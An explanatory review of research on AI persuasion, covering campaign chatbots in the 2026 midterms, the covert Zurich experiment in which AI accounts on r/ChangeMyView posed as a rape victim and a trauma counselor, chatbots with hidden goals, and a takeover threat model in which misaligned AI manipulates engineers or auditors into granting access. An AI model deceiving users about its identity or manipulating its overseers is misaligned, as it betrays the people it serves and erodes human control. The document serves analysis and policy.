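Simon thinks that being persuasive is the easy part, that getting someone's attention is harder, and that changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. A *Science* news feature from August 2026, summarized on the Chinese website Huxiu, reports that only 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

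*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* generalizes the argument. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely that many times as persuasive as average ones. Suppose a message persuades one in 1,000 people who see it and reaches a million. It will persuade 1,000 people. A message that is five times as persuasive but reaches only 20,000 people will persuade 100.

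The cost of persuasion shows the same limit. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a chatbot costs between $48 and $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. These figures include the cost of reaching people. By this estimate, a campaign that replaced human persuaders with AI would save between a quarter and a half of its money. It wouldn't save more because, although generating text costs very little, the campaign would still have to find voters and get them to talk.

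The estimate is based on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate. If a newer model persuaded one and a half times as many people per conversation at the same cost, the cost per person persuaded would fall by a third, to between $32 and $50. Getting people's attention would still be expensive, even with a more persuasive model.

### Looking for effects in the 2026 midterms

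In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found almost no effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 or in foreign influence operations, even though the effects should be visible somewhere if AI can persuade so well.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes midterm campaigns that experimented with conversational AI over text message to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign, 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 10,000 targeted voters, that makes 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. Even if each long conversation had the 12.9-point effect that AI achieved against expert persuaders, the average shift across all 10,000 voters would be 0.02 to 0.04 points.

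Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it by Republicans. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans would have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But the experiments give no reason to expect AI-generated advertisements to persuade people the way a conversation does. The polls would also have already counted any voters the advertisements persuaded early in the campaign. And a polling error of four points, whatever caused it, could easily hide an effect of half a point.

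The influence operations failed more obviously. In OpenAI's first report on covert campaigns that used its models, none of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale measuring how far such campaigns spread. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Since these campaigns never found an audience, we can learn little from them about how an audience would have responded.

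Tadepalli calls the laboratory setting "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source. Tadepalli also suspects that people willing to take part don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This may be true of some participants, but in the contest with expert persuaders, nearly half of the people who began opposed to a policy supported it after talking to AI, which doesn't fit that explanation very well.

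Linch's greater trust in real-world evidence is reasonable for elections, where many people are looking for an effect, but less so for fraud or for delusions that develop in private, where no poll would reveal a change. A reply rate of 1.7 percent is too low for someone who needs half the voters, but it would give a swindler who contacted a million people 17,000 conversations.

### A covert test on Reddit

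Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users whose opinion changes can award a "delta" to the person who changed it.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed the 1,532 comments these accounts posted. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the best, and an account published it after a random delay. In one version of the test, software guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and the models tailored the reply to those traits. In 43 percent of the comments, the AI claimed an identity for itself. Linch mentions accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor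 and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the lead researcher received a formal warning. The users had come to discuss their opinions, and sometimes painful experiences, with other people, and they had no chance to refuse to take part.

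According to Linch, the accounts changed minds more successfully than 98 percent of the forum's users. About one user in 50 therefore did at least as well, so the AI would not count as a superhuman persuader even on this forum. The comparison is also rough, because the human users were not all replying to the same posts or trying equally hard.

The Reddit test is evidence that AI can persuade people who are not paid to listen and who are defending their own opinions. It does not show whether AI can get the attention of people who aren't looking for opposing arguments, because users visit r/ChangeMyView to hear them. The mental health of the users who changed their minds is unknown, and the researchers could not easily have asked about it because the users had not consented to the study.

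### Chatbots that people already consult

The skeptics' argument is strongest when a persuader has to approach strangers, but people come to chatbots on their own. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics. A voter who asks a chatbot about the candidates gives it, for free, the attention that campaigns spend a lot of money to get.

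Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that political campaigns are learning to shape what chatbots tell voters about them. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, which encourages people to run for office, told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control, more control than they realize". His team has built a system for this called CampSight. A campaign that succeeds reaches voters through a source they chose themselves, and they may not realize that the campaign influenced the answer.

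People also seem to be less wary of chatbots than of other people. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people saw chatbots as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading than human sources. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments on everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants believed they were talking either to a chatbot or to another person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had said that an AI's position was fixed or that it had no real opinions, so participants may have seen little point in arguing with it.

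This result conflicts with Zhongren Chen and colleagues' finding that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as a human or an AI. Their experiment was about immigration, and people may argue back against anyone on a subject they care about. Neither result suggests that knowing the source is a machine makes people more resistant.

But access and trust are not enough for political persuasion. Kalla's participants also had a chatbot available for eight weeks, and its covert arguments barely moved them. The risk is probably greatest when users ask for advice about something in which somebody else has a hidden interest. For most people, that is more likely to be a purchase or an investment than a tax policy.

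### How small risks add up

Even if a manipulative chatbot rarely harmed healthy users, they could still make up most of the people it harmed, because there are so many of them. As an invented example, suppose a million people use such a chatbot and 1 percent of them have a lasting vulnerability. If the 10,000 vulnerable users each face a 5 percent risk of serious harm, about 500 will be harmed. If the other 990,000 each face a 0.1 percent risk, about 990 will be harmed. The vulnerable users are 50 times as likely to be harmed, but they make up only about a third of the victims.

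The result depends heavily on the risk for everyone else, as the table shows.

| Risk for people who are not vulnerable | Number of them harmed | Vulnerable people's share of all victims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 990 | 34% |
| 0.05% | 495 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 83% |
| 0.005% | about 50 | 91% |

The minority claim would be roughly true in the last two rows and false in the first two. A study of 1,000 healthy users would be too small to distinguish these rows, because even a risk of 0.1 percent would produce only about one victim. Nobody has measured the real rate of any serious harm from chatbots, so defenders and critics of the minority claim are both partly guessing.

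The mix of victims also depends on whom manipulators have time to approach. Suppose human swindlers contact only the 10,000 vulnerable people. All 500 victims will then be vulnerable, and the minority claim will seem true. If AI lets the swindlers contact the whole million, they will also deceive 990 people who aren't vulnerable, and these will be most of the victims. This can happen even if people are no easier to persuade and the AI is no more persuasive than the humans it replaced. Past records of who fell for human manipulators may be a poor guide to who will fall for automated ones.

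Temporary vulnerability spreads the risk across more people. If, again for illustration, 5 percent of people were vulnerable each year, independently of other years, about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would be vulnerable at some point within ten years. A company that protected only the people who were vulnerable in the first year would miss seven out of every eight people who were vulnerable during the decade.

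The years are not independent. Someone who is isolated this year is more likely to be isolated next year, so the true figure would be lower than 40 percent. It would stay at 5 percent if the same people were vulnerable every year, but bereavement, illness and divorce affect new people all the time, so the figure must lie between the two. Safeguards that respond to a user's current state would therefore protect more people than safeguards based on a list of users with a diagnosis.

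Small average effects can matter in politics for a similar reason. If a covert chatbot reached 30 percent of voters and changed the votes of 1 percent of them, it would change 0.3 percent of all votes, enough to decide a very close election. This example is also invented, and it is pessimistic because Kalla's 1-point shift was in people's views on a policy, not in their votes, and because a rival's chatbot could cancel the effect.

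### A few influential targets

Some of the worst outcomes would require persuading only a few people, such as a government official who can approve a dangerous policy, an executive who can release an unsafe product, or an engineer who can give an AI system access to computers it should not control. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems with harmful objectives could influence the people who audit them. Linch's later essay *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) argues that superhuman manipulation is a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable ways AI could take control from humans.

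People in such jobs are mostly healthy adults and experts in their fields. If they could be manipulated, protecting a vulnerable minority of the public would not prevent the harm.

The difficulty of getting people's attention also gives less protection here. An engineer at an AI company may work with AI systems all day, and a manipulator with only a few targets can spend a lot of time and money on each. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that an AI could also influence a person through their close allies, constituents and social media. An official might reject a claim from a chatbot but accept it from three trusted colleagues, without knowing that they had all heard it from an AI.

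The number of people who could cause the harm matters as much as how easily each one gives in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that any one of 20 engineers could give an AI the access it needs, and that each has a 2 percent chance of being talked into it. If the engineers decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. If two particular engineers both have to agree, the chance falls to 0.02², or 0.04 percent. A rule that requires several people to approve a dangerous action can therefore protect an organization even when none of its members is immune. But the second calculation fails if both engineers rely on the same AI for advice, because whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other.

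The evidence on how easily AI could persuade such people is very thin. Most participants in the experiments were crowd workers, students or ordinary voters, and no experiment tested ministers, chief executives or security engineers on decisions within their own responsibility. In the closest evidence available, knowing a subject gave people only modest protection in the contest with expert persuaders, and self-described expertise gave little or none against an adviser that argued for false answers. Neither finding is good evidence of how a specialist with 20 years of experience would respond.

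We have good reason to expect influential people to do better, since the stakes are high, they have staff who can check claims, and many deal with lobbyists and salespeople every week. But they could also do worse, because they make many decisions outside their specialty and may be short of sleep and time in a crisis. Their subordinates may also hesitate to contradict them, which would leave them with as little disagreement as they would get from a flattering chatbot.

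### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans two kinds of manipulation by AI systems. The first ban protects everyone, not only vulnerable people. It forbids systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if the system seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The second forbids systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

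The second ban covers several lasting vulnerabilities, such as dementia, but does not list grief, lack of sleep or a recent move. Someone in one of these states might have to rely on the first ban, which requires proof of a manipulative or deceptive technique, and that proof could be difficult to get. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, a chatbot with a hidden goal changed people's views on policy about as well without manipulative tactics as with them. A chatbot that only selects true facts to suit its owner may do as much damage as one that uses false urgency, but it is harder to say which forbidden technique it used.

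The ban requires significant harm, which excludes most of what researchers have measured, such as people choosing a sponsored book. Delusional spirals can clearly cause significant harm. The ban also covers systems that have the effect of distorting behavior, even if the company did not intend it. It is much less clear whether sycophancy counts as a "purposefully manipulative" technique, since it is largely a by-product of training.

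Another legal approach is to make companies disclose what their chatbots are doing. Jaidka and Ahmed doubt that this would be enough for cases like the Reddit experiment, where the AI gained credibility by inventing personal experiences. The content of the disclosure seems to matter. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 60 British policy issues on which AI had been especially persuasive. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, whereas a simple label made little difference. But a company or a swindler with a hidden aim is unlikely to disclose it voluntarily.

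### How AI developers treat persuasion

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model reaches a certain level. Developers have treated persuasion inconsistently. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, included persuasion among the risks it tracked. In April 2025 the company removed it, choosing to address it through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers should assess.

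AI companies' restrictions on use are hard to enforce. According to a Washington Post report summarized in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), 39 candidates for the US Congress reported paying for an OpenAI subscription during the 2026 campaign, and campaigns were using the technology to court voters despite the companies' limits. A subscription does not prove a violation, since a campaign can also use a chatbot to plan meetings or check spelling. The same text might be a permitted summary of a candidate's policies or forbidden campaign material, depending on how the campaign uses it.

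Testing a model before release avoids this problem, but the test has to resemble the situations in which manipulation would be dangerous. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns models that could substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm on a large scale. In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues at the company used crowd workers, imaginary investments and bonuses of a few dollars. These experiments can show that one model is more manipulative than another, but not how well either would manipulate a finance minister or the engineer who controls access to the model.
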